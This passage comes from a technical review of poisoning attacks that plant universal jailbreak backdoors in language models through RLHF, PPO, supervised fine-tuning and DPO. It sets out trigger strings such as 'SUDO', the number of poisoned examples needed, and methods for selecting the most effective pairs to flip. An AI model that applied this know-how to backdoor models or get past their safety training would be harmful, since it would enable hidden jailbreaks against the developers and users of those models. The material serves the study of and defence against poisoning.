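$$\Delta - \beta \log \frac{h}{h_0} = -\beta \log \frac{1-h}{1-h_0}$$

Rearranged, this is

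$$\frac{h}{1-h} = \frac{h_0}{1-h_0}\, \exp(\Delta/\beta)$$

Training multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$. This follows from applying $\pi^*$, the optimal policy that Rafailov and colleagues give, to two groups of answers. The table shows the resulting chance of a harmful answer.

| Starting chance | $\Delta/\beta = 2$ | $\Delta/\beta = 4$ | $\Delta/\beta = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
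| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 29% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% |
| 20% | 65% | 93% | 99% |

If the policy starts with a 1% chance of giving the harmful answer, a ratio of 2 raises that chance to about 7%, and a ratio of 6 raises it to about 80%. If it starts at 20%, a ratio of 2 raises it to about 65%. In all these cases, the reward model could prefer the harmful answer on every triggered prompt, and its accuracy with the trigger would then be equally low.

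These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from the study. They are calculated as if the reward model gave all harmful answers to a prompt one score and all refusals another, which no real reward model would do, and as if training reached the optimum.

The formula suggests why the trigger might seem to switch on suddenly. Under greedy decoding, the answer tends to change when the harmful response becomes more likely than the alternative, near $\Delta/\beta = 4.6$ for a 1% starting chance. If extra poison moved the ratio from 4 to 5, the chance of a harmful answer would rise from 36% to 60%. Greedy decoding could turn this steady increase into a change from refusal to compliance on most prompts. Such a change is possible because the reward model's margins did grow with the poison rate, but the published plots rescale the margins and don't give $\Delta$ in points.

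The starting chance also depends on the supervised stage, where the altered data had already trained the SFT model on the attacker's preferred answers after "SUDO". Rando and Tramèr's attack worked without this step, but Sanderson and colleagues found almost no successful attacks in newer models when they started from a clean SFT model and poisoned 5% of the reward model's data.

### Did PPO reach the target?

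Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the SFT model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and the optimum as the belief updated by that evidence. They distinguish between an optimum that describes the wrong behaviour and training that fails to get close to the optimum. An attacker can fail in either way. The optimum may be mostly safe because the SFT model's initial chance of harmful behaviour is too low or the KL penalty is too strong, or the optimum may be harmful but PPO stops before reaching it.

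The two-epoch run gives some evidence of the second obstacle. The optimum depends on the SFT model, the reward model and $\beta$, not on how long PPO runs. If the researchers changed only the number of epochs, then success after two epochs means that the optimum at 3% was already harmful and that one epoch had stopped short of it. The 5% threshold would then partly reflect the choice to train for one epoch, and a smaller attack could succeed if a developer trained for longer.

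The optimum also doesn't depend on how many prompts carry the trigger, provided the reward model stays the same, because it describes the best answer to each prompt separately. More triggered prompts help the policy reach that optimum, and more flipped pairs strengthen the reward model. Raising the poison rate increases both, so it is hard to tell from the ordinary runs which effect matters more between 4% and 5%.

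Theory also gives reasons to expect such a gap. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), PPO-style methods optimize substitute objectives that only approximate the one above. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that even as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the starting model can produce. In theory, a very weak penalty, such as the 0.001 weight Bai and colleagues used, would make almost any lead in reward decisive, but the policy would still have to generate the harmful answers first.

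### Do disagreeing annotators protect the model?

Rando and Tramèr suggested another explanation. RLHF already works despite the noise from annotators' frequent disagreements, so it may also tolerate a few malicious labels. Korbak and colleagues collected figures from two earlier projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

But the reward model is the only part of PPO training that learns from the labels, and it was easy to poison. Ordinary labeling mistakes largely cancel out, but no honest labels counteract the attacker's. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) similarly distinguishes random noise from an attacker who chooses which comparisons to corrupt, and notes that most work on noisy preferences covers only random noise. It is also uncertain whether RLHF tolerates random noise, since *Robust Direct Preference Optimization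 under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes it as sensitive to such noise in its preference data.

The same paper cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker may need to add a large set of poisoned data to mislead RLHF that uses a fixed dataset. This is broadly consistent with the 5% threshold but doesn't explain it, because the resistance Rando and Tramèr saw arose while the policy was generating new answers.

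Disagreement could still matter by changing the size of the reward gap. In the simplified example of the previous section, workers chose the harmless answer 73% of the time, and the best-fitting lead was about one point. If they had chosen it 95% of the time, the lead would have been about three points. At $\beta = 0.5$, the ratios of lead to $\beta$ are 2 and 6. If a policy starts with a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer, the smaller ratio raises that chance to 7% and the larger raises it to 80%.

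This kind of protection may be weaker in practice than in the experiment, because a real attacker's labels would be more consistent than random swaps. If small reward gaps held back the simulated backdoor, a real attacker could widen them and might need to poison less than 5% of the data. No experiment in the 2023 study tests this.

### The limits the researchers state

Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack and think that 5% may be too much for a real attacker to supply. They note several limits to that conclusion, some of which directly affect the 5% figure.

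The reward model learned its reversal from answers by Anthropic's 2022 model, but during PPO it scored answers by the LLaMA-2 models under attack. Those answers may have been harmful in ways it had not learned to reward. In a live project, the attacker could also concentrate on prompts that the developer's own model already tended to answer harmfully. Under the odds formula, moving from prompts with a 1% starting chance of a harmful answer to prompts with a 20% chance would help as much as widening the reward gap by $3.2\beta$. The researchers acknowledge that the attack might behave differently in a full training run that collects its data as it goes.

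Checking the labels, or using separate prompts for the reward model and PPO, could raise the poisoning threshold or stop the attack altogether. "Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback" assumes the developer does neither, because preference data is hard to curate and may get harder to curate if developers automatically collect feedback from millions of unknown chatbot users.

Training was unstable. Besides empty answers, the policies sometimes produced very long, repetitive ones or acknowledged a request without carrying it out. Korbak and colleagues describe a related failure in which, without a KL penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-reward answers and loses the variety of the original model. To address the instability, Rando and Tramèr added examples of broken text to the reward model's data as rejected answers and adjusted the KL coefficient and the number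 of training iterations.

They argue that these flaws leave their main result intact, because the policies did maximize the reward. This is a fair defence of the claim that the backdoor can survive PPO, but a weaker one of the 5% threshold, because the settings they adjusted to keep the text readable also control how far the policy moves towards the poisoned reward. They ran PPO with other triggers only at 3%, and they report one policy for each setting. Another developer with a different KL coefficient, a longer training run or a different random seed might find the threshold at 3% or 8%.

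## The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Rando and Tramèr concluded that PPO is much more robust to poisoning than methods that rely on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and that RLHF is what makes a backdoor universal. They supported the first conclusion with earlier work in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough, and the second with a control that used SFT alone. Later experiments contradict the second conclusion. They also make the first hard to interpret, because the attackers being compared had very different powers over the training text.

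### A hundred examples for a narrow behaviour

The figure of 100 comes from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), by Wan, Wallace and colleagues. They fine-tuned Tk-Instruct, a family of instruction-following models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, on ten classification datasets of about 500 examples each. Their main trigger was the ordinary phrase "James Bond". The attacker labelled negative texts that mentioned it as positive.

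With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond, across 13 tasks absent from training. When the attacker could use only correctly labelled texts, the misclassification rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

This behaviour is narrow, since the model only has to pick the wrong label, but it spread to new tasks. In a second attack, Wan and colleagues trained models to repeat the trigger phrase whatever the task was. The models' answers on unseen tasks were often only a character or two long. The attack was much stronger when the poisoned examples covered more tasks. Placing 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks lowered scores on triggered inputs by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost. Spreading the same number over 36 tasks lowered scores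 by 43 to 46 points. Similarly, the backdoor from Rando and Tramèr's murder-only attack carried over poorly to other subjects.

The difference between 100 examples and the 2,127 flipped pairs that PPO needed is smaller than it looks. Wan and colleagues trained for ten epochs, so their model processed poisoned text about 1,000 times, while the PPO policies processed each triggered prompt once. After two epochs, the misclassification rate was only 21.4%. Choosing between two labels is also easier to learn than complying with any harmful request.

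### The control on the same data

As a control, Rando and Tramèr trained 7B models with SFT alone on the datasets with 5% and 10% poisoning, the two rates at which the PPO attack had worked. The models learned to reproduce the answer the attacker had marked "chosen" after prompts ending in "SUDO". But even with 4,253 poisoned examples, the backdoor did not generalise to the test prompts. Rando and Tramèr took this as confirmation that RLHF was responsible for the generalisation in the PPO attack.

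On this data, SFT was harder to poison than RLHF, the opposite of their first conclusion. The same 2,127 flipped pairs planted a backdoor through the reward model and PPO, but SFT on twice as many did not. The two conclusions are compatible only because they rest on different attacks. The attacker in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* wrote the outputs the model would learn, while the attacker in the control could only swap two existing answers.

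A hypothetical example shows how little such a swap may teach a model trained by imitation. Suppose that 55% of all answers are harmful, independently of one another, and that workers pick the harmless answer in 73% of the pairs that contain one of each. About 44% of the chosen answers are then harmful, which matches what Chehbouni and colleagues found when they read the real chosen answers. Out of every 100 random swaps, about 36 replace a harmless answer with a harmful one, 13 do the reverse and 51 exchange two answers of the same kind. A model that reproduced this data perfectly would answer harmfully 66% of the time with the trigger and 44% without it.

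RLHF can do more with the same pairs, because the reward model learns from both answers and PPO can then make harmful answers more common than they were in the data. SFT has no comparable step. This is an inference from how the two methods work, and the 2023 study did not test it separately.

The control models, trained with SFT alone, were also less harmless to begin with than those trained with PPO. This left less room for a trigger to lower their score, so even a successful supervised backdoor would have stood out less.

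### Supervised backdoors that worked on unseen requests

Evidence against the second conclusion appeared a month before the study. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests that ended in three "magic words" and were paired with harmful answers, plus 100 harmful requests without the words, paired with refusals. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 63.3% of test requests with the magic words and 4.2% of those without them.

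The refusals in the training data kept the backdoor hidden. When the researchers trained the same model on 100 harmful examples with no trigger and no refusals, it complied with 91.8% of requests without a trigger. With only ten examples, it complied with 88.8%. A few supervised examples were therefore enough to make the model comply widely, and the attacker's harder task was to limit compliance to prompts with the trigger.

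Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, needed fewer examples still. They took 20 harmful instructions from AdvBench and used each one twice, once with the trigger and a compliant answer, and once with no trigger and a refusal. They added 400 to 1,000 ordinary conversations and trained for three epochs. They then tested the models on 300 other AdvBench instructions and 50 from a second collection. The success rates on AdvBench were above 90% for Llama-2 chat models of both sizes and for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

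Souly and colleagues ran a larger set of fine-tuning experiments alongside the pretraining work described earlier. They used a language model to generate 2,000 harmful questions and took harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trigger was a string of three Latin-sounding words. Their fine-tuning data mixed harmful questions with the trigger followed by harmful answers, an equal number of harmful questions without it followed by refusals, and harmless instructions. One Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, fine-tuned for one epoch on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered requests and refused every harmful request without the trigger.

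| Experiment | Model | Poisoned examples | Share of fine-tuning set | Complied with trigger | Complied without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 of 200 | 50% | 63.3% | 4.2% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 20 of 1,040 | 1.9% | 94.7% | 3.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-chat | 20 of 640 | 3.1% | 97.3% | 3.0% |
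| Cao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 of 640 | 3.1% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 96% | 0% |

(The rows for Cao and colleagues use a trigger of three short words. Their last column is the share of plain requests that the model did not refuse.)

All of these tests used requests that were absent from training, so a universal jailbreak backdoor does not require RLHF. Model size can't explain the failure of the 2023 control either. The control has the same number of parameters as the first Llama-2 model in the table and comes from the same family, yet it failed with 4,253 poisoned examples, while the Llama-2 model in the table succeeded with 20.

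A supervised backdoor in a developer's own pipeline would also have to survive later safety training. Cao and colleagues retrained their 7B model on 20 refusals and 400 ordinary conversations. After five epochs, the three-word trigger worked only 2% of the time, but a trigger made of lines from Shakespeare, placed before and after the request, still worked 92% of the time. The researchers traced the difference to the model's internal activity. With the short trigger, this activity closely resembled that for the plain request, so training on plain requests changed both. The long trigger dominated the activity, so the same training disturbed the backdoor less.

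### What the attacker may write

The difference is most likely due to the answers that followed the trigger. In the control, each was the worse of two existing answers and was often mild, as in the two flipped pairs that Sanderson and colleagues printed. In their supervised stage, they replaced a refusal with a full harmful answer, and the other supervised attackers also chose answers that clearly agreed to the request. If this explanation is right, much of RLHF's apparent resistance comes from the rule that annotators may rank answers but not write them, and less comes from the training algorithm.

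This is an inference, because the experiments differ in other ways. Most of the later attackers started from chat models that already followed instructions and refused harmful ones, while the control started from a pretrained LLaMA-2 model, which had to learn conversation from scratch. The later datasets also paired the triggered examples with clean refusals, which made the contrast sharp, whereas few of the chosen answers in harmless-base are refusals.

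Cao and colleagues trained the Llama-2 models on only an affirmative opening, without harmful answers, and the models went on to write harmful answers of their own. GPT-3.5 Turbo trained this way produced only the opening, so they trained that model on complete answers.

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a one-word trigger to harmful prompts and trained models to respond with only the word "Sure". On new harmful requests with the trigger, Llama models often said "Sure" and then gave a harmful answer, with success rates of up to about 80%. GPT-3.5 mostly stopped after "Sure". Tan and colleagues contrast this with work by Kong and colleagues, who attached "Sure" to harmless questions and saw a success rate of only about 10%. The supervised examples therefore need to show agreement consistently after harmful requests, which random label swaps do only occasionally.

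An attacker who writes the preferred answer may still have limited success if the model learns from comparisons. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attack on direct preference optimization in which the chosen answer in 10% of the pairs expressed a negative view of AI. The models learned to prefer that answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. The paper suggests that this happened because the method rewards the chosen answer only relative to the rejected one. The attack aimed to instill a stance rather than a jailbreak, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the training method matters as well as the attacker's freedom to write.

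Researchers could test the comparison directly by replacing the flipped answers in harmless-base with clear compliance, then using the same data to train one model by SFT and another through a reward model and PPO. If the threshold for PPO fell from 2,127 pairs to about a hundred, the attacker's inability to write answers would account for most of the gap between the two methods.

Writing the answers also has a disadvantage for the attacker, since explicit harmful answers are easier to spot than swapped labels. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave all 100 of Qi and colleagues' harmful examples the highest harmfulness score. However, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 21 of the answers, and a filter for harmful text would not flag the word "Sure". Wan and colleagues tried a filter that removes the examples a partly trained model finds hardest to predict. Removing 6.3% of the training set this way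 caught half of their poisoned examples, and retraining on the rest cut the misclassification rate to 35.2%.

### Count or share

Souly and colleagues designed their fine-tuning experiments to find out whether an attacker needs a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the data. They varied the number of poisoned examples while increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The count decided the outcome almost entirely. For the Llama model, they fitted the attack success rate (ASR) with a formula in which $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the dataset:

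$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

As $k$ grows, the exponent $0.86^{k}$ shrinks towards zero, so $n$ matters less and less. By this formula, an ASR of 75% takes about 26 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (2.6%) and about 29 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.03%). The formula describes only a rough trend. Its predictions never exceed 86%, although one of the researchers' models reached 96%, and they caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

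Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which the trigger made the model answer in German, the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell sixteenfold. With the learning rate fixed, the number stayed between 50 and 90 across datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. When all the poisoned examples came first, however, later training on clean data weakened the backdoor, and 100,000 clean examples removed it almost completely.

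Tan and colleagues report a similar pattern for the one-word answer, with a threshold of about 50 examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. Clean data probably matters little here for the same reason as in the reward model example.

The experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues don't show what happens when refusals greatly outnumber poisoned answers, as they would in real safety training. Both groups always matched the number of refusals to the number of poisoned answers, so half of the harmful questions carried the trigger. When they added clean data, they added only harmless instructions. One result suggests that the attack still works when refusals dominate. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 90 of 4,500 refusal examples and got an ASR above 90% after the supervised stage.

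Percentages can mislead when comparing that attack with Rando and Tramèr's, because they are shares of different totals. Sanderson and colleagues give their rate as 2% of the refusals, which is less than 0.4% of all 24,500 supervised examples. Rando and Tramèr needed 5% of about 42,500 pairs, or some 2,100, which is more than 20 times the 90 poisoned examples in the supervised attack.

In SFT, the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, at least while the ratio of refusals to poisoned answers stays fixed. Whether this also holds for reward models and PPO is unknown, because Rando and Tramèr used only one dataset size. They suspected that the share matters more in PPO, but they could not determine this from their two-epoch run.

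Souly and colleagues noted in October 2025 that earlier studies of poisoned fine-tuning and preference data, including Rando and Tramèr's, had not tested how success changes with the ratio of clean to poisoned data. An experiment could test this by keeping the 2,127 flipped pairs and adding honest ones. In a dataset of 425,000 comparisons, ten times the size of harmless-base, the flipped pairs would make up 0.5% of the data. They would still be enough if success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, but the attacker would need more than 21,000 if it depends on their share of the data.

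## Direct preference optimization: fewer poisoned pairs, if they are well chosen

PPO probably resisted the flipped pairs because the policy had to write harmful answers itself before the poisoned reward model could reward them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips that step. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, and each flipped pair already contains the answer the attacker wants to promote. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, reported that flipping 0.5% of the pairs in harmless-base, or about 212, was enough to poison a model through DPO, while PPO had needed 5%. But this worked only when they chose the pairs with the help of a model trained on the clean data. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO needed roughly as many as PPO.

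### How the loss works

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ given earlier, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(p, x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(x \mid p)} + \beta \log Z(p)$$

where $Z(p)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The reward model's log-sigmoid loss uses only such differences. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the policy's own probabilities where the reward scores had been:

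$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^{\text{chosen}} \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(x^{\text{chosen}} \mid p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^{\text{rejected}} \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(x^{\text{rejected}} \mid p)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained. Each of the two terms is an answer's implicit reward, written $\hat r_\theta(p, x)$, which is positive if the policy gives the answer a higher probability than the SFT model does. The KL penalty has no separate term because the comparison with the reference model builds it in, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

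The gradient shows what one pair does to the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(p, x^{\text{rejected}}) - \hat r_\theta(p, x^{\text{chosen}})\big)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x^{\text{chosen}} \mid p) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x^{\text{rejected}} \mid p)\big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ scales each pair's contribution. It is 0.5 for all pairs at the start, when the policy and the SFT model are identical, and approaches 1 for pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly.

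When DPO trains on a flipped pair, it pushes the policy towards the more harmful answer after the trigger, even if the policy would almost never have written that answer. Every flipped pair therefore promotes an answer, although in randomly flipped data many of these answers are not harmful.

The penalty weight $\beta$ matters as it does in PPO, because both methods aim at the same optimum. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Pathmanathan and colleagues used in most of their runs, a one-point lead in implicit reward multiplies the odds between two answers by about 22,000, and a lower $\beta$ would multiply them by more. Real training stops long before the odds shift that far, but lower values did make the backdoor stronger when they varied $\beta$ on Llama 2.

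### How they ranked the pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues made their flipped pairs from harmless-base the same way the 2023 study did. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B for two to five epochs, updating only a small set of added weights.

To choose influential pairs, they first trained a DPO policy on the clean dataset. They used it to compute the margin by which each chosen answer's implicit reward exceeded that of the rejected answer, then flipped the pairs with the largest margins. Before the flip, these pairs have almost no effect on training, because the clean policy already ranks them correctly with great confidence. After the flip, that ranking contradicts the labels by the same large margin, so the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ rises towards 1.

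More elaborate selection methods did no better. Ranking pairs by how strongly their gradients pointed in the average direction beat random choice but not the simple score. Spreading the poison over different subjects, by grouping the high-scoring prompts by meaning and drawing evenly from each group, left the backdoor about as strong as before.

They tested the finished models on 200 prompts. GPT-4 rated the answers to triggered prompts from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance. They also measured how far the trigger lowered the clean reward score. These are the Llama 2 results after five epochs:

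| Poison rate (harmless-base) | Flipped pairs | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, selected | Score drop, random | Score drop, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | about 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | about 1,701 | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | about 2,127 | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

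Poisoning up to 1% of the pairs had little effect when they were chosen at random, but when they were chosen deliberately, poisoning 0.5% was enough to raise the rating above 3. On GPT-4's scale, a 3 means the model engages with the request without proper caution, and a 4 means it produces plainly prohibited content.

The two measures conflict for random poisoning. When the poisoning rate rises from 4% to 5%, the GPT-4 rating falls while the score drop grows. The preprint lists the same value, 2.93, for the 5% run after two, four and five epochs, so a copying error is possible.

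### Half a percent against five

The claim that fewer poisoned pairs are enough if they are well chosen comes from comparing 212 selected pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, with random pairs at 4% or 5%. On Llama 2, GPT-4's ratings are nearly the same, at 3.42 for the selected pairs and 3.43 for random pairs at 4%. By the clean reward score, the selected pairs are less effective than the random ones on every model. The figures below are again score drops after five epochs.

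| Model | Selected, 0.5% | Selected, 1% | Random, 4% | Random, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

Poisoning 1% of the data with selected pairs worked about as well as poisoning 4% with random pairs on Llama 2 and Gemma, and better on Mistral. Careful selection thus cut the number of pairs needed about fourfold, from roughly 1,700 to 425, which makes the attack considerably easier.

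The 0.5% result also needed long training. On Llama 2, the GPT-4 rating for the selected pairs was 2.09 after two epochs, barely above the 1.99 for random pairs, and it rose by roughly half a point with each further epoch. Pathmanathan and colleagues treated two epochs as the counterpart of the 2023 pipeline, which trained the reward model for one epoch and the policy for another. After two epochs, 212 selected pairs lowered the score by 0.78 on Llama 2, 0.29 on Mistral and 2.65 on Gemma, while random pairs at 5% lowered it by 2.12, 1.57 and 5.90.

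They compared DPO and PPO directly on random pairs, with 10% of the data poisoned and $\beta$ set to 0.1 for both, and got similar results. They concluded that DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO to random poisoning and that both needed about 4% to 5% of the data to be poisoned. (*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), the shorter version published at the AAAI conference, leaves this conclusion out.) But they tested no rate between 1% and 4%, so the threshold for DPO could be anywhere in that range, and with five epochs it may well be lower than PPO's. With two epochs, Llama 2 behaved much more like the PPO policies, with a score drop of 0.41 at 4% and 2.12 at 5%.

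DPO therefore removes the policy's need to discover harmful answers, but random poisoning became at most somewhat easier. This counts against the idea that discovery was the main obstacle in PPO. One possible reason poisoning didn't get much easier is that a random swap often promotes an answer no more harmful than the one it replaces, as the comparison with supervised fine-tuning showed. Neither method can learn compliance from such a pair.

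### Why the choice of pairs matters

Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two levels of learning, a reward model and then a policy, protect it against well-chosen pairs. They point out that choosing pairs by reward margin hadn't helped Rando and Tramèr. But the widest-margin figures reported above for that attack are reward model accuracies over the whole test set, which count a pair with two harmless answers as much as a clear choice between refusal and compliance. An attack could teach a model to comply and still leave many rankings of milder answers unchanged. The DPO study instead measured how harmful the answers were. Testing whether selection helps only in DPO would require training PPO policies on selected pairs and rating their answers in the same way.

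The content of the pairs is a more likely cause of the gain from selection than the gradient. A pair on which a clean policy is very confident probably sets a clear refusal against a clear answer, which is the contrast the attacker needs. The gradient alone can't explain the gain, because a large lead at most doubles a flipped pair's weight in it, as in the reward model.

In the previous section's invented example, 36 of every 100 random swaps replaced a harmless answer with a harmful one and 13 did the reverse, a net 23 in the attacker's favour. If every selected pair replaced a harmless answer with a harmful one, the attacker would need about a quarter as many pairs. The measured saving is close to that, but this may be a coincidence because the example's numbers are invented. The implicit reward also adds up over all the words in an answer, so the ranking may favour long answers, which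 give the policy more text to learn from.

Selection also mattered in other kinds of training. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), the success of backdoor attacks on LLaMA-3-8B ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the choice of poisoned examples, with the trigger and number of examples held fixed. Ranking examples individually did not always produce the best set, so a better choice of 212 pairs might do more than the DPO study found. The wide range also makes any single random baseline unreliable. An unlucky draw at a 1% poisoning rate and a lucky one at 4% would produce an apparent threshold between those rates. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack on DPO training for models that read images, choosing the poisoned pairs also brought consistent gains, but altering the images brought larger ones.

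### What the attacker would have to know

Pathmanathan and colleagues ranked the pairs using the complete clean dataset and the model under attack, neither of which an annotator has. The other workers' comparisons may not exist yet, and the developer may not have said which model the data will train.

A ranking made with one model may also be wrong for another. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, or about 47 of 212, whereas two random selections of that size would share about one. Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could rank pairs with an open model and use them against a similar closed one, but they did not test this by training one model on pairs selected with another. Pairs outside a model's top 212 might still work well against it.

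Selecting strong pairs is also difficult because an annotator has to write the prompt before seeing the two answers. The annotator might recover part of the advantage of selection by favouring prompts that tend to draw one refusal and one compliant answer, but nobody has measured how much.

An attacker who publishes a finished preference dataset is much better placed, because they have every pair, can train a model on the clean version and can then choose which pairs to alter. Poisoning 0.5% to 1% of the pairs could realistically be enough for this attacker if the developer trains a model similar to the one the attacker used to rank the pairs.

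The trigger is still essential for keeping the number of poisoned pairs small. Pathmanathan and colleagues also flipped labels on Mistral's data without adding a trigger, to make the model harmful on all prompts. Even with selected pairs, they had to flip 25% of the dataset, more than 10,000 pairs, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. As in the reward model, the honest labels counteract flipped labels that have no trigger.

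### Other algorithms and other models

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied the 2023 attack to DPO and three of the many related methods, and questioned the robustness of all four. Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines the supervised and preference stages and needs no reference model.

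A larger comparison covers most of the remaining questions about algorithms and models, but its attacks are not jailbreaks. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned the preference training of 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mainly using DPO. In one kind of attack, the trigger made a model mention a target subject (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). They took 3% of the pairs in Anthropic's full dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, added the trigger "What do you think?" to the prompts, and had GPT-4o-mini work the subject into the chosen answers. Another kind swapped labels to lower the quality of the answers, such as their helpfulness or honesty. For neither kind did they measure how often a model complies with harmful requests.

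Size did not reliably protect models from the attack. The table shows how many percentage points the trigger added to the share of answers that mentioned the subject, averaged over the four subjects.

| Model family | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 8.0 (0.5B), 31.0 (7B) | 78.3 (14B), 54.0 (32B) |
| Llama-2 | 66.9 (7B) | 12.0 (13B) |
| Yi-1.5 | 2.3 (6B) | 0.7 (9B) |

The choice of trigger may account for some of these differences. When Fu and colleagues repeated the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B with "SUDO" in place of "What do you think?", success rose from 5.6 to 96.6 points. With "please" it was 6.7, presumably because many unpoisoned prompts contain the word. The triggers that Rando and Tramèr found about equally effective were mostly rarer strings. The 22-model comparison used one of the weaker triggers, so a model that looks resistant in it, such as Llama-3-8B,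 may be vulnerable to a stronger one.

A backdoor can also respond to more than one exact string. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues ended the poisoned prompts with "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025", and the clean ones with 2022 or 2023. The helpfulness score of Llama-3-8B's answers fell from about 63 to 27 with the poisoned years. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year had appeared in training.

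### A curve instead of a threshold

Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found what they call a log-linear relationship. The logarithm of the frequency $f$ with which the model mentions the subject rises in a straight line with the poison rate $r$. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, they fitted

$$\log f = 143.37\, r - 7.41$$

Here $r$ is a fraction, and each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The formula gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a 1% poisoning rate, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

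They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can have a substantial effect. Their own formula suggests otherwise for this case, because nearly all of the effect comes from the last percentage points of poisoned data and almost none from the first. The relationship can't hold indefinitely, since a frequency can't exceed 100%. For Trump in the same model, the fitted line passes 100% before the poison rate reaches 3%, and it matches the data less well.

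A curve of this shape could look like a threshold under greedy decoding. Fu and colleagues sampled their models' answers at random, so they could detect a behaviour that appeared in one answer out of 400. The apparent jump in PPO might be the same kind of growth, but brand mentions learned through DPO are only indirect evidence for that.

Fu and colleagues also ran the attack in the supervised stage, with the same subjects. Average success went from 3.6 to 86.4 points for Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, and from 42.5 to 95.3 for Llama-3-8B. In both stages, the attacker's text was the chosen answer. The attacker's freedom to write answers therefore can't explain the whole gap between supervised and preference training, at least when the goal is to insert a name. (Fu and colleagues don't say whether clean preference training followed the poisoned supervised stage. It might have undone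 some of the damage, as it did when Sanderson and colleagues trained a backdoored model with clean DPO.)

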